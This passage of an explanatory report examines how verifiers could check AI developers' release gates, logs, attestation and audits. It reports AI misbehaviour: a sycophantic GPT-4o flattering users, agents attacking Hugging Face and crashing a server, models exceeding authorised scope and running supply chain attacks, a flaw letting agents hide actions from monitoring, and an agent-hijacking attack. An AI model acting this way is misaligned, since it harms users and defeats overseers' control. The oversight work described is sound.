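For each override, the verifier then asks whether the stated reason was available at the time, whether the person who approved it was also responsible for meeting the launch date, and what happened next. If a developer expanded because "the failures affect only one filter, which we will fix by Friday", the verifier can check whether the failures were limited to that filter and whether it was fixed by Friday. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists release gates, escalation and override controls among the subjects that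 a company's own auditors could examine. They could follow up an override within days, while an outside verifier might arrive months later.

### Comparing times

A gate can affect a launch only if the review finishes while the developer can still change its plans. The verifier therefore compares when the review finished with when the rollout expanded and when changing plans became difficult. Changing plans may become difficult well before the expansion, such as when the company signs a contract with a launch customer or invites journalists to an event.

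A gate can still be effective when the schedule is tight. Sun Journal reports an OpenAI representative's account of how the company prepared for the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. Company leaders realised that there would be little time for testing, so in April they agreed to launch an earlier version, which the safety team had already tested, if the evaluations turned up anything alarming. A verifier could check whether that version was ready to deploy on launch day and whether anyone had written down what would count as "alarming". Without both, the plan would have been hard to carry out.

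The verifier should time a withdrawal from the first sign of trouble. The access tests described earlier start timing at the order to withdraw, but the longer delay may come before it. If a company takes three days to decide and ten minutes to switch off a model, faster software won't help much. The verifier should record when the first adverse result appeared, when a person recognised it as a problem, when somebody with authority ordered the withdrawal, and when the last access route closed.

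### Gates that have never stopped anything

Many gates will have a record of only passes. Such a gate may be able to stop a bad release but not have received one yet. It may be unneeded because earlier checks remove every release it would stop. Or it may have no effect, so the rollout would expand even after a bad result.

A history of expansions alone hardly distinguishes a working gate, which stops every failing release, from an inert one, which stops none. Suppose the verifier initially considers the two equally likely and assumes that 5% of releases reaching the gate fail. A working gate would allow three expansions in a row with probability 0.95³, or 86%, and an inert gate would always allow them. After three expansions, the probability that the gate is inert has risen from 50% to 54%. After twenty, it is 74%, so a long run of expansions is mild evidence against the gate. If the verifier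 recalculates all twenty results and finds that the releases passed, the probability returns to 50%, because both kinds of gate would have let them through.

The verifier also cannot infer that the gate works just because the release caused no harm. The PCAOB similarly cautions auditors not to assume that a control is effective just because they found no errors in the accounts. They have to test the control directly.

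A *seeded failure test* does this by giving the gate a known bad result, under safe conditions, and checking whether expansion stops. In the invented rollout, the verifier could add four made-up serious failures to the results for a group of dummy accounts that is due to move to a wider stage. The analyst and the approver receive the report in the usual way. The developer's head of security knows about the test and can end it, and a separate block prevents any real account from gaining access. Afterwards, the verifier marks the data as a test so that nobody mistakes it for a real incident.

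The outcome also helps to locate a fault.

| What happens after the bad result | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|
| Nobody notices and the group expands | Nobody examined the result properly, so the third claim fails |
| The approver notices but expands without giving a reason | Somebody examined the result, but it didn't determine exposure |
| The approver records an override with a reason | The procedure for overrides ran; the verifier still has to judge the reason |
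| The approver holds the release, but the API opens anyway | The gate doesn't control every route |
| The approver holds the release and exposure stays the same | The gate worked for this kind of failure |

A successful test shows that the gate can stop a rollout, but not whether the gate is needed. To find that out, the verifier has to seed a fault earlier in the process. It could give the pre-release testers a model with one safeguard switched off, in an isolated environment, and see whether that model ever reaches the gate. If the testers catch it every time, there is seldom anything left for the gate to stop. The gate may still be worth keeping, since testers sometimes miss faults.

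Passing one unannounced test doesn't show that the gate is reliable. After ten such tests without a miss, the verifier can say with 95% confidence only that the gate misses fewer than about 26% of such results (1 − 0.05^(1/10), the formula used earlier for three clean gates). Lowering that limit to 10% takes 29 clean tests. One miss in ten tests raises the limit to 39%.

Even ten tests are hard to arrange when a person makes the decision. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. With three gates per release, a developer would face about ten gates a year, and no developer will let a verifier falsify the results at all of them. The verifier can run more tests on dummy groups and smaller expansions, as long as the same people make those decisions in the same way.

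When software makes the decision, the verifier can run hundreds of tests in an afternoon. Repeating one test adds very little, because a gate that blocks a catastrophic failure rate every time may still treat a blank field as zero. The inputs should include a failure rate just above the limit, a missing result, a result left over from the previous model version, and a "pass" from a calculation that never finished.

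I think the most serious objection to seeded failures is that they teach people to distrust real ones. An approver who has seen four false alarms may decide that the fifth is another test. The usual remedy is to require staff to treat every bad result as real until someone outside the release team says otherwise. The verifier can check whether staff followed that rule after the tests began.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

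OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a release decision that went wrong. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Both looked good, but some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered whether to withhold the update because of those doubts alone, and launched it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting the results of the automated evaluations and A/B tests override the testers' judgement.

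By OpenAI's account, people examined the adverse result but had no criterion for judging it. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, and the evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI describes no blocking test that the update failed, so a verifier who asked for a list of overrides might have received an empty list.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. The GPT-4o update could have passed a compliance review of the launch procedure. The procedure's weakness was that it did not define how much weight to give a tester's doubt in the decision.

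OpenAI started rolling the update back about three days after its full release. The rollout had begun on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The monitoring that exposed the problem took place over the next two days, after the update had reached everyone. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. It started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

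Outsiders could observe parts of this. Users were using the changed model, and Willison had written about the new system prompt before OpenAI published its full account. OpenAI is the only source for the testers' doubts, the A/B results and the reasons for launching. Its admission is more credible than a favorable claim would be, because it embarrassed the company, but a verifier would still want the testers' notes with their original dates.

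OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. A verifier could test that promise by collecting testers' comments from every launch since May 2025, picking out those that expressed doubt, and tracing each one to a decision. If none of these comments ever led to a delay, the verifier would need to look more closely at whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

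### Microsoft's GPT-4 tests in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release. In its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) called the board's review process comprehensive and said the companies had used it for several models, including GPT-4.

Roose (2024) reported a different order of events in the New York Times. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo also said the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

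Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said that "more research" had shown that Bing ran "a small flight" (a limited live test) that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

Microsoft's 2023 statement that the board had reviewed GPT-4 could be accurate even though people in India had already used an early version without that review. A verifier would catch this by comparing the approval date with the date any user first had access, instead of with the public launch date. The verifier would also have to check early versions and other product names, because the version used in India was not labelled GPT-4.

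Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* describes public evidence of a troubled test in late 2022. Semafor quotes a Microsoft executive who wrote that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type" and later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Starting from users' complaints on public forums and tracing them forward, rather than starting from the team's own analysis, could have revealed those cases.

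Users' reports showed outsiders that the chatbot behaved oddly, but not which model produced the answers. Microsoft's denial carried weight for a while, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* mentioned it when telling readers they would probably find the allegations disappointing. Shaw may have received bad information, which is a reason to ask for serving logs instead of a statement.

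Shaw's correction confirms the test, the model and the missing review. It doesn't address Kokotajlo's claim that the board failed to act once it knew, or give the number of users or the date of the later approval. Other accounts don't fill these gaps. US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan restated the allegation in a letter to Altman, but they relied on press reporting. Madhyamam, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, adds that OpenAI reportedly advised against the test and that a board member, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting. A verifier would need the safety board's minutes to establish what it did.

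### OpenAI's safety committee

Evidence that a committee has delayed a release is directly relevant to the fourth claim. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, can require safety measures, including halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the court transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. He added that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that it had met no pushback.

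Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than a press statement, because a false answer can have legal consequences. Outsiders can confirm from the transcript that Kolter said this, but not which models he meant, when the committee made the requests, what results prompted them or how long the releases waited. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has published none of these details.

A verifier with access could check both requests fairly quickly. It would find the planned release date in a document that predates the committee's request and compare it with the date the first outside account used the model. It would also check what changed between those dates. A two-week wait is better evidence of an effective gate if the developer fixed a safeguard during that time than if nothing happened.

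The committee can act only on results that reach it. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, three days after agents had crashed an internal server, and agents went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face that month. These were internal tests rather than stages of a rollout, but a verifier would trace results to decisions in the same way. The June warning led to a decision to continue. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the warning. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff, and its members serve part-time.

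Courthouse News reports that McCauley, a former OpenAI board member, testified that the board's members had lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed". A verifier should therefore compare the committee's papers with the incident tracker and list any severe results missing from the papers.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). If the report is right, a bad test result stopped a wider release, which is what developers claim their gates will do.

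Outsiders can check whether the model is on public sale, but they can't tell why OpenAI held it back, since a shortage of computing power or a weak product would look the same. They have to rely on the company and the newspaper's reporting for the test results and for the link between those results and the decision. People could still be using the model even though its public launch was cancelled, so the verifier would still check each route of access.

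The verifier would then look for an October launch plan that predates the tests, the test results, and a criterion that someone wrote before seeing those results. The criterion may be the hardest to find. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's risk framework was supposed to set out safeguards for "critical" models before any model reached that level, but that OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra "critical" without updating the framework. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework. If OpenAI had no written limit for how often GPT-6.1 Astra could exceed its authorised scope, the decision to stop the launch rested on somebody's judgement that the results were bad enough. That judgement may well have been right, but a verifier couldn't use it to predict what OpenAI would do with a slightly better result.

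## Confirming that the records describe the system users received

A verifier who has matched the approvals, tested the accounts and recalculated the failure rate may still have examined accurate records of a different system from the one users received. The transcripts might come from one version of the model while the API served another, or an engineer might have changed a filter after the tests. In September 2026, for example, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The results are therefore evidence about the model, not the configuration that OpenAI released.

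The developer first has to specify what "the system" includes. OpenAI protects Astra with refusals trained into the model, classifiers that cover the whole system, and offline detection of abuse. A record that identifies only the model's weights would cover only the refusals. A full description would also include the system prompt, the filter settings and any fallback model.

The verifier can then use an append-only log to detect later changes to that description, hardware attestation to identify the software on a machine, and a statistical comparison to check whether the live service answers like the model in the records.

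### Append-only logs

A *hash* is a fixed-length code that software computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the developer publishes the hash of its stage-two configuration in March, a verifier can hash the file it receives in June and check that the hashes match. The hash doesn't disclose the file, but someone could identify a short record by hashing likely guesses, so the developer should add a long random number to each record before hashing it.

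With a *Merkle tree*, the developer can cover any number of records with a single hash. For four records, A to D, it works like this:

1. The developer hashes each record.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same with C and D.
3. It joins those two hashes and hashes them again. The final hash is the *root*, which the developer publishes.

Changing any record changes the root. To prove that record C is in the tree, the developer supplies the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The verifier hashes C, combines it with the hash of D, combines the result with the joint hash of A and B, and checks that the outcome equals the published root. The hashes the developer supplies are called an *inclusion proof*. A proof for a tree of four records contains two hashes, and each doubling of the number of records adds one. A proof for the 400 exposure changes in the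 invented rollout contains at most nine, and a proof for 1,048,576 records contains 20. With SHA-256, a common hash function, 20 hashes are 640 bytes.

A log is append-only if each new root covers all the old records, unchanged and in the same order, plus the new ones. The developer can prove this with a short list of hashes, so a verifier who kept an old root can detect a deleted or rewritten entry without downloading the whole log.

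A dishonest developer could still keep two logs, showing the verifier one in which the filter was on throughout stage two and a regulator another in which it was off for a week. Each log would pass every check described so far. The usual defence is to recruit *witnesses*, outside organisations that each store the last root they saw and sign a new root only after checking that it extends the old one. Verifiers then reject any root without enough signatures.

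The protection depends on how many witnesses must sign a root. If there are five witnesses and a root needs two signatures, the developer can show each log to a different pair and get both signed without any witness doing anything wrong. If a root needs four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both logs. The witnesses also have to be independent of the developer and of each other, since five subsidiaries of one company provide no more protection than a single witness.

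An inclusion proof with dated witness signatures shows that a record existed by that date and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show that the record was true when written, so if an engineer logs "filter on" while the filter is off, the log preserves the error. The proof also doesn't reveal changes that nobody logged, so the verifier still has to check the records against the serving system's own history.

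Logs are most useful for proving that one event came before another. If the developer logs the gate criterion before stage two begins, it can't loosen the limit unnoticed after seeing the results. Logging the criterion takes almost no effort and provides the dated criterion that the third claim requires.

### Hardware attestation

An attestation lets someone outside the company check what software a machine loaded without relying on the developer's records. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how this works on recent Intel and AMD processors. These chips can run software in an *enclave*, a protected environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. A client, such as a user's phone or a verifier's computer, checks the enclave as follows:

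1. The manufacturer burns a secret into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. These hashes are called *measurements*.
3. The client sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and that number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
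4. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
5. If everything matches, the client encrypts its data with a key from the report. Only that enclave can decrypt it.

The expected values are useful only if somebody knows which software they represent. Trask and colleagues therefore want developers to make their builds reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical program and hash. One honest person can then expose a substitution by publishing a different hash. The chip's lowest-level code is closed, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for that part.

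Apple combines attestation with a public log in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that process some AI requests from its phones and computers. Apple publishes the measurements of each software release in an append-only log, and a device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements appear there. The device makes the comparison automatically, so users don't need to understand hashes to be protected. But the device can only confirm that the server's software is in the log. Researchers have to inspect that software to find out what it does.

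*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) extends the method from the software to the model. An auditor loads encrypted test questions and code into an enclave, and the developer loads the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test, signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score, and publishes the statement in a log. When a user later sends a prompt, another enclave retrieves the statement, hashes the model it has loaded, and stops if that hash differs from the one in the statement. The user receives the answer with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the score. In a staged rollout, a verifier could compare the model's hash in the gate report with the hash attached to users' answers.

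Their prototype ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors (GPUs). It generated 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a production version on suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. Trask and colleagues put the overhead on such hardware below 5%, but that figure comes from measurements NVIDIA published in 2023 on its own H100 chips.

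To fit the model into the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues compressed it by storing its weights less precisely. Their protocol allows a developer to audit a compressed copy and serve the full model, with an attestation that the copy was made from the original. But the two can behave differently, so a user could check every signature and still be relying on the score of a somewhat different model. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the compressed copy in the enclave answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the uncompressed model on a GPU answered 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could handle at once.

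Attestation also covers only what the chip measured. If the filter runs on another machine, or the enclave loads its access list after starting, the measurements will match even if the filter or the list is wrong. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote login, where an administrator could change the code after the chip has signed its hash. The verifier should therefore ask for a list of every component that affects exposure and mark which ones the measurements include.

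Attestation also can't reveal an undeclared route to the model. If a contractor runs a copy of the weights without a filter on an undeclared machine, nobody will ask that machine for a report, and every declared machine will still pass. Apple's devices protect their owners by refusing to contact unlisted servers, but the contractor's software doesn't have to make that check.

Attackers can compromise the hardware itself. Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks on enclaves, including one published in 2025. They suggest repeating an audit on chips from different manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the result harder to forge, but it also makes the model and the audit questions easier to steal, because breaking any one of the enclaves is enough to leak them.

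### Comparing live answers with a reference model

The verifier can also test the service from outside. It sends the same questions to the live service and to a reference copy of the model the developer evaluated, then checks whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the verifier has to compare a statistic over many questions, such as the share of correct answers.

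*Attestable Audits* tested the same compressed model on three machine configurations, with 500 questions each, and reported scores of 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%. It attributes such differences to random sampling. A verifier who treated any gap of four percentage points as proof that the developer had substituted a different model would have been wrong in this case.

Suppose the verifier wants to detect the difference between the 58.9% model and the 51.4% model. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are identical and a 5% chance of missing a real difference of this size. If the two models answer correctly at rates p₁ and p₂, the number of questions to send to each is approximately:

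n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the false-alarm rate and 1.645 to the miss rate. These values give an n of about 1,140. With only 500 questions, the verifier would miss the difference about a third of the time.

The choice of prompts can matter even more than their number. On a test for toxic answers, the compressed model in the enclave failed 2.4% of the time and the uncompressed one 2.6%. If those were the true rates, the verifier would need about 158,000 prompts to tell the models apart. But a missing filter is easy to detect with prompts that should trigger it. Suppose the service refuses 95% of these prompts with the filter on and 60% with it off. The verifier sends 30 of them and concludes that the filter is off if the service refuses 24 or fewer. The chance of a wrong conclusion is then below 1%, whether the filter is on or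 off.

A verifier who runs the test every day needs a lower false-alarm rate, as with repeated gate calculations. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per test raises the number of questions needed from about 1,140 to about 2,130.

A substitution that affects only some requests is much harder to detect. If the service sends one request in ten to the compressed model, the difference in scores shrinks from 7.5 points to 0.75, and the verifier needs about 112,000 questions. An announced fallback to an older model could produce the same mixture, so the verifier should group the answers by the model named in the serving log.

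A developer could also cheat by recognising the verifier's questions and sending only those to the evaluated model. The verifier can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and mixing the questions with other requests. Even then, a pass shows only that the two systems answered these questions similarly. A developer could retrain the model to behave differently on one narrow subject without affecting its score on a general test. A failure does not reveal the cause, since a new system prompt, a different randomness setting or a substituted model could each change the answers.

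The main difficulty is getting a trustworthy reference copy, since asking the questions takes few resources. If the developer runs the copy, the developer could make the same change to it and to the system users receive, and the comparison would find no difference. Few evaluators can run their own copy, because developers rarely share the weights of their leading models.

The table shows how the techniques would perform against five faults in the invented rollout.

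| Fault | Append-only log | Attestation | Comparison of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody rewrites an approval after logging it | Detects it | No help | No help |
| An engineer records the filter as on when it is off | Preserves the false entry | Detects it if the measurements cover the filter's settings | Detects it with about 30 suitable prompts |
| The API serves a compressed model | No help if the log names the full model | Detects it if the report includes the hash of the weights | Usually detects it with about 1,140 questions |
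| One API request in ten goes to the compressed model | No help | Detects it if clients check the report behind every answer | Needs about 112,000 questions |
| A contractor runs an unfiltered copy that nobody declared | No help | No help | No help |

To find the contractor's copy, the verifier has to go back to looking for unlisted routes. Even a count of sessions on the developer's own machines would miss that copy if the contractor runs it elsewhere.

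### Inspecting a system without exposing its secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit inspection, because it could let someone copy the model's weights or learn how a filter works and look for ways around it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. They add that the EU's code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, which leaves developers and evaluators to negotiate it.

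One way to address developers' secrecy concerns is to let the verifier examine the material on the developer's premises and take away only its conclusions. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three reviewers whose findings METR published spent six days at OpenAI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* says they used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board on which the agents had communicated. Working on site solved the secrecy problem for the transcripts, but the reviewers' conclusions were still limited because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

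Inspectors may need more material than they can read on a screen. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, proposes that outside assessors of training runs use machines the developer controls, with limits on how quickly data can leave them. A rollout verifier could likewise run its own analysis on the developer's machines and export a few pages of totals.

Redacted reports protect secrets too, but readers can't judge what is missing. A Merkle tree partly solves this problem. The verifier builds a tree from the paragraphs of the full report, publishes the root, and releases only the paragraphs that contain no secrets. Readers can then confirm that each released paragraph belongs to the original, and a regulator who receives the full text can confirm that it is the same report. Neither check shows that the redactions were necessary, so someone who has read the full report needs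 to review them.

### The AVERI and Google DeepMind pilot

The evaluator, too, may need to keep its test prompts secret. If a developer sees them, it can train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will be too high. Sending prompts through an ordinary API exposes them to the developer. The alternative is for the developer to hand over the weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

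A pilot reported in August 2026 aimed to protect both sides. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an enclave on Google's cloud. It used prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts.

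Attestation alone wasn't enough, because the developer and the evaluator each had code that they didn't want the other to read. If AVERI couldn't read Google's code, it couldn't be sure that the code wouldn't copy its prompts out of the enclave. PySyft, a program by the nonprofit OpenMined, is designed to handle this as follows:

1. One party starts the enclave. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
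2. Both parties request a signed report and check the software.
3. Each uploads its confidential files and code, with secret passages redacted. A tool confirms that the redacted passages call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
4. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code. The evaluation runs only after both approve.
5. The enclave releases the result to whichever parties they agreed on beforehand.

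According to MINT Research, only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a safety score for the model, so the only public result is that the method ran on real secrets from two organisations. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that an earlier trial by Anthropic and AISI in 2024 used only public material.

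*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical report gives reasons to qualify this. Google couldn't run the model entirely on open-source components, so the parties couldn't inspect or approve all the code, and AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing this. Outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system because they depend on private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

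An enclave normally protects its users because the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to read the data. In this pilot, the cloud provider was Google, the company AVERI wanted to keep from seeing the prompts. The enclave probably makes an accidental leak much less likely than a contract would, but protection against a deliberate leak still depends partly on trusting Google.

The pilot also leaves open whether the tested copy matched the one the public used. Google loaded a copy of Gemini into the enclave, and the technical report describes no comparison between that copy and the live service. The approved list of functions is meant to stop hidden code from sending prompts out, but hidden code that used only those functions could still make the model answer more cautiously than the public version does. A verifier could get better evidence that the copies match by having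 the live servers attest to the same hash of the weights, or by sending non-secret prompts to both copies and comparing the answers.

In a staged rollout, the same design could protect users' conversations. The developer would load the 30,000 transcripts from stage two into an enclave, and the verifier would load a program that labels serious failures. Only the failure counts would leave the enclave. The developer wouldn't learn how the verifier detects failures, and the verifier wouldn't keep any conversations. The developer would need to have logged the transcripts' hashes during the stage, since otherwise it could remove embarrassing transcripts before loading the rest.

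The approach is still too slow to repeat at every change. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Any update to the measured software also changes the measurements, so both parties would have to check them again. The pilot used a small model that fits on a single GPU. Larger models will need many enclaves connected by encrypted links, which Trask and colleagues describe as the next step.

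## Who does the verifying, and what a report can conclude

Google chose to let AVERI test Gemini inside an enclave and could have refused. A verifier of staged rollout controls also needs the developer's permission to read access logs and gate reports and to question approvers. Much of what the verifier can conclude therefore depends on its agreement with the developer, which sets what the verifier may see, who pays it and what it may publish.

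### Four kinds of verifier

An *audit firm* knows how to trace approvals, draw samples and classify deviations, because it does the same with payrolls and accounts. But the company normally hires and pays the firm, which has a reason to be lenient if it wants to keep the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contract terms so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Accountants may also be unable to tell whether a session contains a serious safeguard failure, so the firm would need to bring in people who can.

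*Specialist evaluators* have that expertise but often see little of the company. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received API access to the final model, to a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. This let METR test the model but not trace how OpenAI decided to release it. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers can't tell whether the approval process changed the post.

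*Government institutes* don't depend on the developer for money. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can act on websites for its users, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two vulnerabilities that it first thought were useless to attackers, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time. However, CAISI had this access under a voluntary agreement, and a government can have its own interests. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 and later lifted the restrictions.

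*Embedded assessors* work inside the company. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, who could use OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. Outside testers with only an API would have struggled to find it, and a gate that relied on this monitoring could have received a clean result because the monitoring missed the hidden actions.

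OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Payment and publication terms can differ between embedded assessments. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions.

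| Verifier | Typical access | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit firm | Records, systems and staff, for a fixed period | Usually the developer | Usually the developer, which passes the report to customers |
| Specialist evaluator | Mainly the model, through an API | Varies | The evaluator, but METR needed OpenAI's approval |
| Government institute | The model, sometimes before release | The public | The institute, within its agreement with the developer |
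| Embedded assessor | Internal code, documents and selected staff | Varies; Transluce takes no fee | The assessor, subject to the developer's redactions |

The best verifier for a staged rollout would probably be a team led by an audit firm or an embedded assessor, with specialists to label sessions and attack the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest subcontracting and consortia where one organisation lacks some of the necessary skills.

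### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an auditor checked and how much they took on trust. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor assumes | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The company's statements are largely true | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 |
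| AAL-2, moderate | The areas it sampled are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Several months | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Nobody is using an evasion technique or a cryptographic flaw unknown to the experts | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

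At AAL-1, auditors test a system through an API, read a limited set of documents and interview key staff. They can find basic failures in the safeguards but not gaps between documentation and practice. In a rollout, this evidence partly supports the first claim, that the control is in place as described. For the other three claims, auditors would mostly repeat what the developer said.

AAL-2 auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They read release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, interview staff in several departments, and check that the model they tested is the one in use. They also rerun a sample of the company's evaluations, which the Frontier Model Forum calls replication testing. One of the paper's example conclusions for this level is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

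An AAL-2 audit could support the first three claims at the gates it examined. If every result was a pass, it would give only weak support to the fourth, that the result determines exposure. The paper doesn't list a seeded failure test, in which the auditor feeds the gate a known bad result, among the methods for this level, so an auditor would have to add one. AAL-2 can also miss problems in systems outside the sample. For example, an auditor who sampled Anthropic's main API but not its vendors' environments could have missed the reported access to Claude Mythos Preview.

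AAL-3 auditors review major deployments and safety exceptions as they happen, with authority to examine any system or decision. They could therefore see an override before anyone could alter the record, and check the fourth claim across a series of releases. AAL-4 adds hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, and rewards for staff who report unaccounted-for computing. Those rewards could lead someone to report the contractor's undeclared copy of the model, which none of the three technical methods discussed earlier can detect.

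Only the lower levels are practical so far. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 with investment. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organisations would benefit from more demand for audits. But Brundage and colleagues are candid about what audits can't detect, including at the levels they recommend.

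### OpenAI's November 2026 agreements

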